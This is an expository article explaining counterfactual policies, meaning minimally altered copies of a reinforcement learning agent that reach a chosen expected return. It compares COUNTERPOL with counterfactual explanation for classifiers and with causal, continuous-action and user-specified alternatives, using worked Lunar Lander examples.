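# Counterfactual policies as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

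## Background: policies, returns and explanation by contrast

A counterfactual policy is an altered copy of a trained agent that earns a different score, chosen beforehand by the person asking, but otherwise acts as much like the original as possible. The comparison is meant to explain the original's score. If a small change in behaviour is enough to change the score, then the score presumably depended on the behaviour that changed. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023) proposed the idea for reinforcement learning agents in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* and named the procedure that finds such copies COUNTERPOL. The agent, the score and a way of changing both come from reinforcement learning, while the search for the smallest change comes from earlier work on classifiers, where the standard example is a person refused a bank loan.

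### A lander between two flags

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and rewarding the results. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on is called its environment. Lunar Lander, an environment that can illustrate most of the terms, is a small simulation in which a craft drops from the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad between two flags.

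At each step the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation. In *Lunar Lander*, a simulation described on Gymnasium's reference page, the state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for angle and rate of turn, and two that record whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent then picks an action, which in *Lunar Lander* is one of four: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a single number. The lander's reward is higher the nearer it is to the pad and the slower it is moving, and lower the more it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame in which the main engine fires subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame in which a side engine fires subtracts 0.03.

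An episode is one attempt, which ends when the craft crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return, and Gymnasium counts a return of 200 or more as a solution. A descent that burns the main engine for 200 frames loses 60 points for fuel, much less than the 200-point difference between a safe landing and a crash. The return ranks flights but doesn't show how they differ, since a flight that uses little fuel and settles outside the flags can have about the same return as one that wastes fuel and settles between them.

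Many definitions of return multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so an agent does slightly better by reaching the reward sooner. If γ is 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

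A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Here it always assigns a probability to each action in each state. When the craft is low and falling fast, for example, a policy might fire the main engine with probability 0.9 and do nothing with probability 0.1. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the many numbers inside it.

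Since the opening push is random and the policy itself draws its actions at random, the same policy earns different returns from one episode to the next. What one wants to know is the average, the expected return, J:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order, and E stands for the average over all the episodes that π might produce. No handy formula gives J for Lunar Lander. In practice one runs the policy for a number of episodes, each of which is a rollout, and averages their returns. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped the training of one lander partway and had a policy with an average return of about 50. It flies, but not well.

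To improve a policy, one needs to know in which direction to change its parameters. Suppose the return depends on a single decision, and averages 100 if the agent fires the engine and −100 if it doesn't. A policy that fires with probability p then has an expected return of J = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100. At p = 0.5 the expected return is 0, and each increase of 0.1 in p adds 20 points. The policy gradient is the corresponding slope with respect to all the network's parameters at once. It gives the direction in which expected return rises fastest.

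A real agent has to estimate the gradient from rollouts. REINFORCE, an early method from 1992, does this by playing some episodes, looking up the return that followed each action, and adjusting the policy's parameters. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this adjustment as raising the (log-)probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering that of actions that lead to low ones. The new policy then plays fresh episodes and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to label individual actions as good, because helpful actions appear more often in episodes that went well, and with enough episodes that is sufficient. A step against the gradient makes the policy worse, which is of no use in ordinary training but is what one needs to build a slightly worse copy for comparison.

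### Two ways to measure a difference in conduct

"Acts as much like the original as possible" requires a numerical measure of similarity. In any one state, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, so one can compare two policies state by state and average the results. In the earlier example of the low, fast-falling craft, ignoring the side engines, the original policy, P, fires the main engine with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1. An altered policy, Q, gives each of the two actions probability 0.5.

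The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4

The total variation distance between P and Q is the amount of probability that has to move from one action to the other to turn P into Q. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used training method, gives a second interpretation. If the distance between two policies is at most α in every state, one can link their random draws so that, at each step until they diverge, they give the same action with probability at least 1 − α. With a distance of 0.4, linked draws from P and Q can give the same action six times in ten.

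The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, works with ratios instead. For each action one takes the logarithm of the first probability over the second, weights it by the first probability, and adds up:

KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the quantity as the information lost when Q stands in for P. It is zero only when the two are the same. Unlike a distance on a map, it depends on where one starts:

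KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

KL divergence also has no upper bound. If Q fires the engine every time, its total variation distance from P is only 0.1, since only a tenth of the probability has moved. But KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because P sometimes does nothing and Q never does. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies to policies, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the original pair, that bound is 0.43 and the true value is 0.4. So a small KL divergence, the measure COUNTERPOL uses, guarantees a small total variation distance, but a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence.

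### The refused loan

The other half of the idea, counterfactual explanation, began with people affected by automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) discussed whether European data protection law obliges a company to explain what its algorithm did. Describing the inner workings of a model with millions of variables would help few applicants, so they proposed telling a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have granted it on £45,000.

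To find such a statement, one holds the trained model f fixed and searches over inputs. Let x be the original input, y′ the output one would like to see, and x′ the altered input. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows with the gap between the output and the desired output y′, and the second, d, grows with the distance between the altered input and the original. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. Wachter and colleagues raise λ step by step, solving again each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

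Their experiments predicted numbers rather than yes-or-no labels. A small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, on a scale where 0 is the average student. Each counterfactual changed a student's inputs so that the predicted score became 0. For a student at 0.17, a little above average, it lowered the exam score from 39 to 34. For a black student at −0.77, it raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and changed the race to white. The second counterfactual showed that the model relied on race, and nobody had to inspect the model's internals to find this.

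These answers came from the third distance they tried. With the ordinary squared distance, and race held to its two permitted values, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even absurd changes to them added little to the distance. Rescaling each feature by its spread brought the grades back into a sensible range, and adding up absolute rather than squared changes left them untouched. The model and the students were the same throughout, so the differences came from the choice of distance, which defines "the smallest change" and therefore shapes the explanation.

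If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of race, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

Later work turned the proposal into a list of requirements. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, illustrate them with Alice, whom a bank has refused a mortgage based on her income, credit score, education and age. Validity means that the altered input gets the desired output, so the model would approve Alice if she followed the advice. Proximity means that the change is small. If a raise of $10,000 is enough, it is a better answer than a raise of $50,000. Sparsity means that few features change, since Alice will find it easier to work on her income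 alone than on everything at once. Adding a term to the objective can penalise the number of altered features. Actionability limits the search to features Alice can change, which rules out advice to become ten years younger, even if that would be a small change.

*RecourseBench* (2026), a test suite for these methods, stresses that the demands conflict. It scores validity as the share of cases in which a method reaches the desired label, proximity as the average distance between original and altered input, and sparsity as the average number of features changed. One large change may be sparser than several small ones but further from the original input. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) instead makes validity a requirement and compares only the altered inputs that meet it. It also measures plausibility, the distance from the altered input to the nearest real example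 in the training data. The need for such a measure was clear from the start, because the same kind of search, run on an image classifier, can flip the label with changes too faint to see, which are valid and very close to the original but tell a human viewer almost nothing.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, raise a different objection, which is that a counterfactual tells people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there." Features depend on one another. Alice cannot take a degree without also growing older, and a search that treats education and age as independent will miss this.

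### Why this rather than that

Research from outside computing suggests that people want this sort of answer. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gathered work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. Its best-known conclusion is that people who ask why something happened are asking why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't mention the alternative. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it. "The room was stuffy" could answer the first version, and "the window was jammed" could answer the second. Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the asker had in mind the *foil*.

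Which causes are worth mentioning depends on the foil. In an example from *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a farmer asks why the barn burned down. Oxygen was necessary for the fire, but the neighbouring barns had oxygen too and did not burn. A cigarette in the hay is a proper answer because the other barns had none. The philosopher Peter Lipton formulated this rule as the Difference Condition, which requires an explanation to cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. A contrastive question is also easier to answer than a bare "why", as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes in reporting Lipton's argument, because one needs only the difference between two cases and can ignore most of the causes.

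*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites experimental evidence that people also prefer contrastive explanations for their own sake, and ask for them especially when something seems abnormal. In one of the studies it cites, users wanted them more when an application's behaviour seemed inappropriate. This evidence is decent support for asking contrastive questions, but most of it comes from people discussing everyday events, and it doesn't show whether a contrast produced by an optimiser will satisfy them. People also tend to pick foils that resemble the fact, which is more directly relevant to the insistence on small changes. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) remarks that "why a crow rather than a magpie?" is a likelier question than "why a crow rather than an emu?"

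In the loan case, the applicant supplies the foil, which is the approval they had hoped for. The search finds the counterfactual, the higher income that would have led to approval.

The same division carries over to an agent, but there is a choice about what to alter. The most obvious option is to treat the state as the input and the action as the output, and ask what the lander would have had to observe to fire a different engine. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, describes counterfactual explanation for agents this way and notes that the approach is still rare in the field. Such an explanation covers one decision at a time. Someone who watches the half-trained lander average 50 points over many flights is more likely to wonder about how it flies in general. To explain that, we can alter the policy, aim for a different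 expected return, and keep the new policy close to the old one. The question is then how little the agent's behaviour would have to change for its expected return to be 100, or 0, instead of 50.

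## What a counterfactual policy is, and what else the phrase means

Deshmukh and colleagues turned that question into an optimisation problem, and the policy that solves it is the counterfactual policy. Other researchers also use "counterfactual" when they explain agents, and several call their own result a counterfactual policy, but their aims differ. When applied to the same crashed landing, their methods give answers that seem to contradict one another if read as answers to a single question.

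### The definition beside its classifier version

For a classifier, Deshmukh and colleagues write the problem much as Wachter and colleagues did. With a fixed classifier f, an original input x₀ and a desired label y, the counterfactual is the input x that minimises

CE(f(x), y) + k · ‖x₀ − x‖²

CE is the cross-entropy, which is near zero when f gives the label y a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls. The other term is the squared distance between the two inputs, with a weight k. For an agent, they replace both terms. If π₀ is the original policy, the counterfactual policy is the π that minimises

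|J(π) − target| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The first term is the gap, in points, between the expected return and the target return. The second is the closeness penalty, which is k times the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over states.

| Part of the problem | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the search alters | the input x | the policy π |
| What it holds fixed | the classifier f | the environment and its rewards |
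| Output | a label | the expected return J(π) |
| What the asker chooses | a different label | a target return |
| Distance from the original | squared distance between inputs | KL divergence between policies |

Here the trained network is the input that varies, and the environment takes the place of f, mapping a policy to an expected return. The method therefore directly probes how the return depends on behaviour in this environment, starting from the behaviour the agent learned. There is also no natural foil like the loan applicant's approval, so someone has to choose a target return, which may be lower than the original policy's. Kobialka and colleagues' counterfactual strategies follow the same pattern in environments whose probabilities are fully known.

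Deshmukh and colleagues describe their setting as non-causal. They do not model the hidden causes of any particular outcome, and J(π) is an average over new episodes, each with its own randomness. The word "non-causal" could mislead, because the method does run the altered policy in the environment. We can therefore learn what would happen if somebody flew that policy from now on, but not how a past flight would have gone under it.

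### One crash

A simplified landing with invented numbers makes the differences easier to see. Only one decision matters. At a certain height the craft is falling fast, and the policy fires the main engine with probability 0.7 or coasts with probability 0.3. The air is steady in three out of four flights, and the rest have a gust that the agent cannot sense.

- Firing in steady air ends in a safe landing and a return of 200.
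- Firing in a gust ends in a light crash and a return of −100.
- Coasting ends in a hard crash and a return of −125, whatever the air does.

Firing therefore averages 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 100 = 125. A policy that fires with probability p has an expected return of

J = 125p − 125(1 − p) = 250p − 125

At p = 0.7 the average return is 50, the same as the half-trained lander's. At p = 0.9 it is 100, so for a target return of 100 the counterfactual policy fires nine times in ten instead of seven. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154. With k at 10, the objective is about 1.5 for this policy and 50 for the original, which has zero divergence from itself but misses the target by 50 points. Only one policy averages 100 in this example because there is a single decision. A real lander makes many decisions, so many policies can average 100, and the closeness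 penalty determines which one is selected.

In one failed flight, the agent coasted, the craft hit the ground hard, and the wreck came to rest to the right of the flags. What would have had to be different for the flight to succeed?

### A different state

One kind of counterfactual explanation changes the state and keeps the policy the same. For example, the agent would have fired if the craft had been a little lower. In 2021, Olson and colleagues produced explanations of this kind for agents that play Atari games by altering the game image until the agent's action changed.

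*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives an exact version for environments with a limited number of discrete states. Each state is described by a list of factors, and the distance between two states is the sum of the differences in numerical factors, such as position, plus the number of categorical factors, such as colour, that differ. A minimal counterfactual is a state at the smallest distance from the original in which the policy takes a different action. The search starts from the original state and works outwards one unit of change at a time, checking the policy's action in each state it reaches. It also maps the connected region around the original state in which the action stays the same.

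In one test, a simulated taxi stood at the same landmark as its passenger, and the trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. The region for this action contained only three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one unit made the agent drive instead. This is sensible because a pickup depends on both positions but not on the destination. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger, the region covered 125 states. A half-trained agent in that state drove north, the wrong way, and its region contained a single state, so any change altered its action.

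This is a useful way to find brittle decisions, but it doesn't use the return. A change of state that flips the action may make the episode better, worse or no different. Elashkin and Grumberg also assume a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, which isn't true of the crashed lander's policy. The lander coasted because of a random draw that goes that way three times in ten, and a different result would have made it fire in the same state.

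### The same flight with another action

Someone else may want to know whether firing would have saved the craft on this particular flight, in the air it actually met. Answering that requires keeping the chance events exactly as they were and changing only the action, which is difficult because nobody observed those events.

The usual tool is a structural causal model, which writes the next state as a fixed function of the present state, the action and a hidden noise variable:

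S′ = f(S, A, U)

All the randomness is in U. To work out what would have happened under a different action, one infers U from what did happen, changes the action, and applies f again with the inferred U. The inference gives a posterior distribution, which is the probability of each value of U given the observed outcome.

In the crash, U includes the gust, and the position of the wreck is evidence about it. Suppose that a coasting craft ends up to the right of the flags in nine gusty flights out of ten, but in only one steady flight out of ten. Before anyone looks at the wreck, the probability of a gust is 0.25. Afterwards it is

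(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75

So there was probably a gust, and firing the engine would probably have ended in a crash too. The expected return of this flight if the engine had fired is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × (−100) = −25.

"With a small change, the agent would have scored 100" is therefore true of the counterfactual policy, which averages 100 over many flights, but false of this flight, on which firing would have scored either 200 or −100, and more likely −100. A changed action can also score more on a single flight than any policy averages. If the wreck had come from a flight in steady air, changing one action would have scored 200, while no policy in this example averages more than 125.

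Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, extended this reasoning from one decision to a whole episode. They work with Markov decision processes, environments in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. These environments specify the probabilities but not f, so they use the Gumbel-max model as f. It scores each possible next state by adding a random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the state's probability. The state with the highest score occurs. This reproduces the environment's probabilities exactly. To infer the noise, one can draw many sets of random numbers and discard those that would not have led to the observed next state. Replaying the remaining sets with a different action gives the probability of each outcome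 in the altered episode.

If any number of actions could change, the replay would become a search for the best possible episode. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore let only a fixed number of actions differ from the observed ones, and work backwards from the last step to find the best changes. Because the inference leaves some uncertainty about the noise, the solution has to be a rule rather than a single list of actions. The rule, which they call a counterfactual policy, gives an action for each state the replay might reach, each time step and each number of changes already made. It is a policy in the technical sense, but it applies only to one past episode and would not be used to control the next one.

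Tsirtsis and colleagues tried the method on records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the therapist's choice among eleven themes for a session. With three changes allowed, the improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth. For one patient it was 9.5%. In that patient's case, the changes clustered at three sessions, the first after the patient had begun to get worse following a partial recovery. The method repeatedly replaced work on the patient's patterns of thought with behavioural activation, a more practical approach, and a clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial thought this sensible. That is encouraging, but it is one expert's view of one case, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say the usefulness of the results depends crucially on the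 causal model they assumed.

### When the observed episode drops out

The crashed landing shows how much depends on it. Coasting leads to a hard crash, either on the pad or to the right of it, and firing leads to a safe landing or a light crash, so the two actions have no outcome in common. In the Gumbel-max model each outcome has its own random number, so the hard crash on the right is evidence only about the numbers for coasting's outcomes. The replay therefore ignores the position of the wreck, which suggested a gust, and gives firing its ordinary 75% chance of a safe landing and an expected return of 125.

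Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this happens in general. If the observed step and the altered step have no possible next state in common, the Gumbel-max probabilities for the altered step are those of the environment. They call the resulting answer interventional, meaning that it describes what the action does on average and is not influenced by the observed episode. This is hard to avoid over many steps because an altered episode tends to drift away from the original.

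The remedy is to search only among alternatives that the observed episode still influences. Requiring influence at every step can leave few alternatives to the original path, so the method requires it only at least once within a chosen number of steps. In a small grid world, an agent had fallen into a dangerous square at the third step. With a limit of six steps, the search found nothing better, because every permitted path led back to the same square. Raising the limit to seven allowed it to find a way to the goal.

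Dropping the requirement can produce good advice that has little to do with the observed case. In a simulated epidemic with one infected person and nine susceptible ones, the observed strategy was to do nothing. An unrestricted search found a strategy of vaccinating the infected person immediately, which in this model removes that person from the population, so the epidemic never started. Anyone could have recommended that without looking at the observed epidemic. This problem doesn't arise for a counterfactual policy in Deshmukh and colleagues' sense, because it is interventional by design and isn't tied to a particular episode.

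### Many causal models for the same records

The Gumbel-max model gave the crashed flight an expected return of 125 with the engine on, and the gust model gave −25. Both models fit the flight records, so we can't use the records alone to choose between them. We could learn from the records that firing the engine ends in a safe landing in 75% of flights and that coasting leaves the wreck on the right in 30%. We couldn't learn how often the same air would have produced both results, because no two flights meet the same air. The overlap has to be at least 5% of all flights, since 75 and 30 add up to 105, and it can be as much as 30%. Given a wreck on the right, the chance that firing would have saved the craft is therefore between one in six and certainty, and the expected return is between −50 and 200.

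Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas that give such bounds for any transition without searching through all the compatible models. Without further assumptions, the bounds are often useless. In one example with only three states, the probability of a certain outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. They therefore require causal models to satisfy counterfactual stability and monotonicity. Under counterfactual stability, which the Gumbel-max model also satisfies, the outcome stays as observed unless the change makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome must not make it less likely in the altered episode, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur must not become more likely. The Gumbel-max model violates monotonicity in the same example, where it raises the probability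 of an outcome from 0.6 to 0.65 even though that outcome was possible on the observed step and did not occur. With both assumptions, the lower and upper bounds are both exactly 0.6.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) turns these bounds into an explanation. The method takes an episode whose return was below a threshold and searches for the fewest action changes that guarantee an expected return of at least that threshold under every causal model that satisfies the two assumptions. Because the environment's probabilities usually come from limited data, the method replaces each one with a range. It works backwards through the episode and assumes the least favourable probabilities at each step. In the crashed landing, switching to the engine guarantees an expected return of −50, which would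 meet a threshold of −60 but not one of 100, and there is no other action to try.

Of the four alternatives, the one from Lally and colleagues is the closest in form to COUNTERPOL. Both look for the smallest change that brings an expected return to a chosen level. Both can also target a lower return, since Lally and colleagues also define the fewest changes that would have turned a success into a failure. But Lally and colleagues change the actions in one episode and count how many they changed, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues change a policy and measure the change by KL divergence.

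In the experiments, a deliberately poor policy that took a random action half the time produced 100 episodes in each environment. The method learned each environment's probabilities from 100,000 other simulated episodes. The table shows the worst-case expected return across all admissible causal models when the method could change all but one of an episode's actions. In GridWorld, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid to a goal and has to avoid a fire. The agent has to avoid holes in Frozen Lake and another plane in Aircraft.

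| Environment | Probabilities known exactly | Probabilities learned from data | Learned from data, Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, moves succeed 90% of the time | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, moves succeed 40% of the time | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Learning from data made results only slightly worse, except in Aircraft. The Gumbel-max model did worse than Lally and colleagues' method in every environment, though the comparison is somewhat tilted because it measures worst-case performance, which only their method is designed to optimise. Results also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations in the easier GridWorld of 104 for their method and 233 for Gumbel-max. More worryingly, Gumbel-max often underestimated how many actions would have to change, so anyone relying on it might stop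 making changes too soon.

More ordinary flight records would not remove the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing the causal model. In the easier GridWorld, the optimal policy has a true expected return of 333. The average bounds on that return were 183 to 398 with 10,000 training episodes and 241 to 389 with a million. With the exact probabilities, they were still 249 to 387.

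In one GridWorld episode, the best small change for a modest target was not part of the best change for a more ambitious one. The agent had walked into the fire. With one change allowed, the method altered the agent's second move and sent it back towards the start. Most of the replayed paths then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the method kept the original second move and altered the move that had led into the fire, and over 60% of the paths reached the goal.

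### A better sequence of throttle settings

So far the lander could only fire or coast. Many real controllers choose an amount, such as a throttle setting or a dose, and counting changed actions then makes little sense because every action could change slightly. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that starts from the same state as an observed one, earns a higher return and differs from it as little as possible. Their distance adds up the relative changes:

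D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

Here aₜ is the observed action at step t, a′ₜ is the new one, and δ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling a dose counts as a change of about 1, whether the dose was large or small. If δ is small, switching on an engine that was off counts as an extremely large change, even though it is exactly what the coasting lander in our crash needs.

Dong and colleagues find the sequences by training a new policy with an established learning algorithm for continuous actions. The policy receives the ordinary rewards and, at the end of each attempt, a penalty proportional to D. They call this a counterfactual policy too. It learns from a set of observed sequences at once, and it can follow fixed rules in certain states, such as a doctor's instructions. Their main example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who receives insulin every three minutes.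 The controller's return over one observed hour was 12.8. An alternative sequence had a return of 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, equivalent to changing each of the hour's 20 doses by about 6%. It also followed a rule that fixed the dose at 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL.

For *Lunar Lander*, they cut flights into stretches of 20 steps and counted how often the method found at least one better alternative within a fixed number of tries. It succeeded for 81% of the test stretches, and for 82% when the training covered three different strengths of gravity. The baseline, running the original policy again from the same starting point, succeeded for 61% and 50%. With a rule that kept both engines off whenever the craft had little sideways speed, the method did worse than the baseline, at 31% and 42%. Each test set contained only 12 stretches, although the figures are averages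 over seven training runs.

The baseline can beat half or more of the observed stretches simply by flying the original policy again. In the simplified landing, a single new attempt by that policy beats −125 seven times in ten, because it fires that often and even a light crash scores −100. Dong and colleagues don't use causal models, so their alternatives don't keep the chance conditions of the observed flight. Their method finds a better flight that could have happened from the same point, but doesn't establish whether it would have happened under those conditions. They also don't set a target return. Any improvement on the observed return is enough, and a weight sets how much extra distance a further improvement is worth.

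### A controller of the user's own

Finally, a user may already have an alternative in mind. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to answer questions about a trained agent. A user can describe a different controller in words, and the language models turn the description into code. For the crashed landing, an engineer might ask what would happen if the craft always fired at that height. The expected return would be 125, higher than the counterfactual policy's 100.

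This is a contrastive question, and the foil is the one the user cares about. But it involves no search for a small change, and the new controller doesn't depend on the old one. The engineer's rule would average 125 even if the agent had never existed. The new controller might differ from the agent in one decision or in all of them, and if it differs in all of them, the gap in return can't be traced to any one.

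## What the changed policy is asked to achieve: a return or a behaviour

In the simplified landing, a policy can reach a target return of 100 but not 150, because even firing every time gives an average of only 125. A policy can also meet a target in ways that have little to do with what the person asking wanted to know.

### Which returns are possible

The landing has two deterministic policies, always firing and always coasting, with average returns of 125 and −125. A policy must randomise to get an average between them. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, randomising is always enough. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* that the expected return from each state varies smoothly with the action probabilities, and that the attainable values form a connected set that includes its boundary. J is an average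 of those values over the starting states, so it takes every value from the worst policy's to the best policy's.

The return changes smoothly with the policy, but not proportionally. In one of their examples, an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish or wait a step and choose again. If it collects with probability μ at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, its expected return is μ/(1 − 0.9(1 − μ)). Halving μ from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the return from 1 to 0.91, and μ has to fall to about 0.09 before the return drops to 0.5. Gradually blending one policy into another moves the return in only one direction if the two differ in a single state, but the return can rise and fall along the way if they differ in several. Shifting an agent part of the way towards a better policy may therefore make it worse.

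When the environment's probabilities are known and no state can recur within an episode, one can construct a policy that meets the target exactly. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) does this by setting a new target after every step. Each new target is attainable from the current state, and the new targets average out to the original one. The method also handles several totals at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. For a lander, one could ask for an average return of 100 and a limit on fuel. Dima and colleagues want agents that don't maximise, because maximising a flawed measure can lead to extreme actions. They use the remaining freedom for safety criteria and do not look for the policy closest to an existing one.

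The proof covers every possible assignment of probabilities to states, but a real agent's network is further restricted because it computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, and perhaps no setting of them gives the required combination. *Lunar Lander* is also not a finite problem, because its positions and speeds are continuous.

### Upward and downward targets

For the half-trained lander, whose return averages 50, Deshmukh and colleagues set two higher targets, 100 and 150, and two lower ones, 0 and −50. The higher targets are used to find what the agent could most easily do better, and the lower ones to find which of its present habits its return depends on.

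The upward and downward counterfactuals can concern different decisions. Suppose a lander makes two choices per flight. It brakes in time with probability 0.98 and loses 250 points if it doesn't. It saves fuel with probability 0.5 and gains 40 points if it does. Perfect braking would add only 5 points, so to gain 15, the lander must get at least 10 from saving fuel more often. To lose 15 points, it only has to fail to brake in time in another 6% of flights. That change has a KL divergence of 0.03 at the braking decision, whereas losing the same 15 points through fuel would take a divergence of 0.41 at the fuel decision. The upward counterfactual therefore mainly changes fuel use, while the downward one changes almost only braking.

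Deshmukh and colleagues prove that their search becomes equivalent to trust-region training, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* introduced, when the target is the maximum possible return. Their proof uses the fact that J can never exceed this target, so the gap is the target minus J. Minimising the gap plus k times the KL divergence is then the same as maximising J minus k times the KL divergence. The same algebra holds for any target above the best attainable average, such as 150 in the simplified landing. Someone who sets such a target gets a better-trained agent, and comparing it with the original shows what further training would have changed.

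If an agent already earns the maximum return, the target for a changed policy can only be a lower return. Deshmukh and colleagues had such an agent in *CartPole*, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, each step earns one point, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart runs too far to one side, or 500 steps have passed. Their agent averaged the maximum of 500, and one of their targets was 250.

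### What an average leaves out

A target return of 250 doesn't distinguish between policies with different weaknesses. One policy could average 250 by keeping the pole up for about 250 steps every time. Another could balance it for all 500 steps in half its episodes and drop it almost at once in the rest. The first might have a slow drift that it fails to correct, and the second might be unable to cope with certain starting positions.

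In the simplified landing, the original policy averages 50, although no flight scores 50. It scores 200 in 52.5% of flights, −100 in 17.5% and −125 in 30%. The counterfactual policy for a target of 100 doubles the average but still coasts in a tenth of its flights, so its worst tenth still consists entirely of hard crashes at −125.

One response is to compare policies by their whole distribution of returns across episodes, as *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) does. An average can also hide how sensitive an agent is to small changes in its policy. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) applied many slightly different training updates to the same policy and measured the return of each resulting policy. For a simulated two-legged walker, these returns had a standard deviation of 799 under a standard training method and 196 under a variant that penalised heavy tails in the predicted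 returns, with comparable average performance. If almost any small change to a policy moves its return by hundreds of points, then finding a counterfactual policy that does so is weak evidence about what the return depended on.

One could also put the target on the distribution itself. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, penalise the distance of each episode's return, G, from the target. COUNTERPOL penalises only the distance of the average:

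COUNTERPOL: |E[G] − target|

Ávila Pires and colleagues: E|G − target|

With a target of 250 in *CartPole*, the policy that alternates between 500 and nearly 0 has a penalty of about 0 under the first formula and about 250 under the second. The steady policy has a penalty near 0 under both.

To hit a total in every episode, the agent has to track how much it has collected so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore add a running total, the stock, to the state. They start it at minus the target and add each reward to it, and the agent tries to end the episode with the stock at zero. If the agent should collect three apples, the stock starts at −3. In the video game Pong, they trained a single agent and changed its target score by changing the starting stock. Its average score was within about a quarter of a point of the target for targets of 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −4. With a target of 4, it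 averaged only 2.26, probably because too little of its training data came from such high scores.

The stock complicates explanation. A *CartPole* agent that aims for a return of exactly 250 has to balance the pole and then let it fall at the right step. The original agent receives only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, so it cannot count steps. The counterfactual policy would need an input that the original lacks, and the two policies would differ largely because only one of them can count.

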